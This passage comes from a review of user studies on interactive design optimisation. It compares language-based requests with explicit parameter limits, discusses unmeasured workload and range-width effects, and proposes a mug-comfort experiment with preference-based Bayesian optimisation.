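But the language system does not enforce such a limit. It can only choose among eight candidates. If each candidate had an independent 20% chance of satisfying a request, at least one would do so 83% of the time. For a demanding request that only 5% of candidates satisfy, the figure falls to 34%, and the rest of the time the system suggests something that doesn't satisfy the request. One participant asked for a score of at least 80 and found that the suggestions did not quite match. People adapted by making less precise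 requests. Another participant, for example, stopped asking for changes to particular settings and described the result he wanted, which worked better.

With explicit limits, the designer can see on the screen what she has excluded and change it at any time. Niwa and colleagues think this visibility helps explain the higher agency scores. One participant trusted the system with explicit limits more because it seemed to listen.

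Another participant developed a sense of what worked over time and could then narrow the search with forbidden regions. This suggests that a designer could start with wide ranges, steer with rough requests, and set exact limits only after seeing enough results to know them. A language model could also turn "the text is too small" into a proposed range for the designer to confirm. Niwa and colleagues cite earlier systems that translate vague requests into formal constraints, but their own studies did not test this combination.

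### Work that these studies did not measure

In all three projects, the designers could read a design's quality from a chart. Chan and colleagues measured quality by time and overshoot distance, and the other two projects calculated it from a formula. The designers had to decide where to search and how to trade one score against another, but they never had to judge whether a design was good. In Niwa's and Mo's tasks, the designers' taste could not affect the scores, so a page they found ugly could still score well.

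This limits how far the workload results apply to the owner of a table-wiping robot. She has no score, so all her effort goes into comparing one wipe with another. Chan's optimiser saved designers the effort of deciding what to try next, which a preference-based optimiser already does for her. The study supports giving that decision to a program, but it doesn't show whether 40 judgements without a score would be bearable, or whether they would still be consistent by the end.

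None of these studies varied only the width of the ranges. Both of Chan's groups had the same ranges, and so did all the conditions in Niwa's first study. Mo's designers narrowed the search themselves, so any benefit depends on both how well they understood the task and how much they excluded.

The question matters in practice because researchers often set ranges on little evidence. Chan and colleagues describe one virtual-reality technique whose developers narrowed the ranges using a theory of how bees swarm, then fixed the values in a pilot with three people. For another technique, a pilot with five people determined the lower and upper bounds. As with the trimmed exoskeleton ranges, bounds that only span the values five users liked would exclude a similar sixth user's favourite value one time in three.

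A direct test would need a task where people judge quality without a score. A study from *Perception, Prototyping, and Inspiration in Design*, a session at the engineering design conference IDETC, used a suitable one. In it, 56 people compared pairs of mugs and judged which would be more comfortable to hold, and a Bayesian optimiser used their choices to adjust the mug's dimensions. An experimenter could repeat this but halve the range of each dimension for half of the participants, and record how many comparisons each person needs and how tiring they find them.

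Each person would also have to compare the final mug from the narrow search with one from the wide search. Otherwise, a range that excluded the most comfortable handle would look like a success, because participants would finish sooner and never know what they had missed. The groups would need to be larger than Chan's, with about 32 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in spatial error, and more if the effect on workload is smaller.
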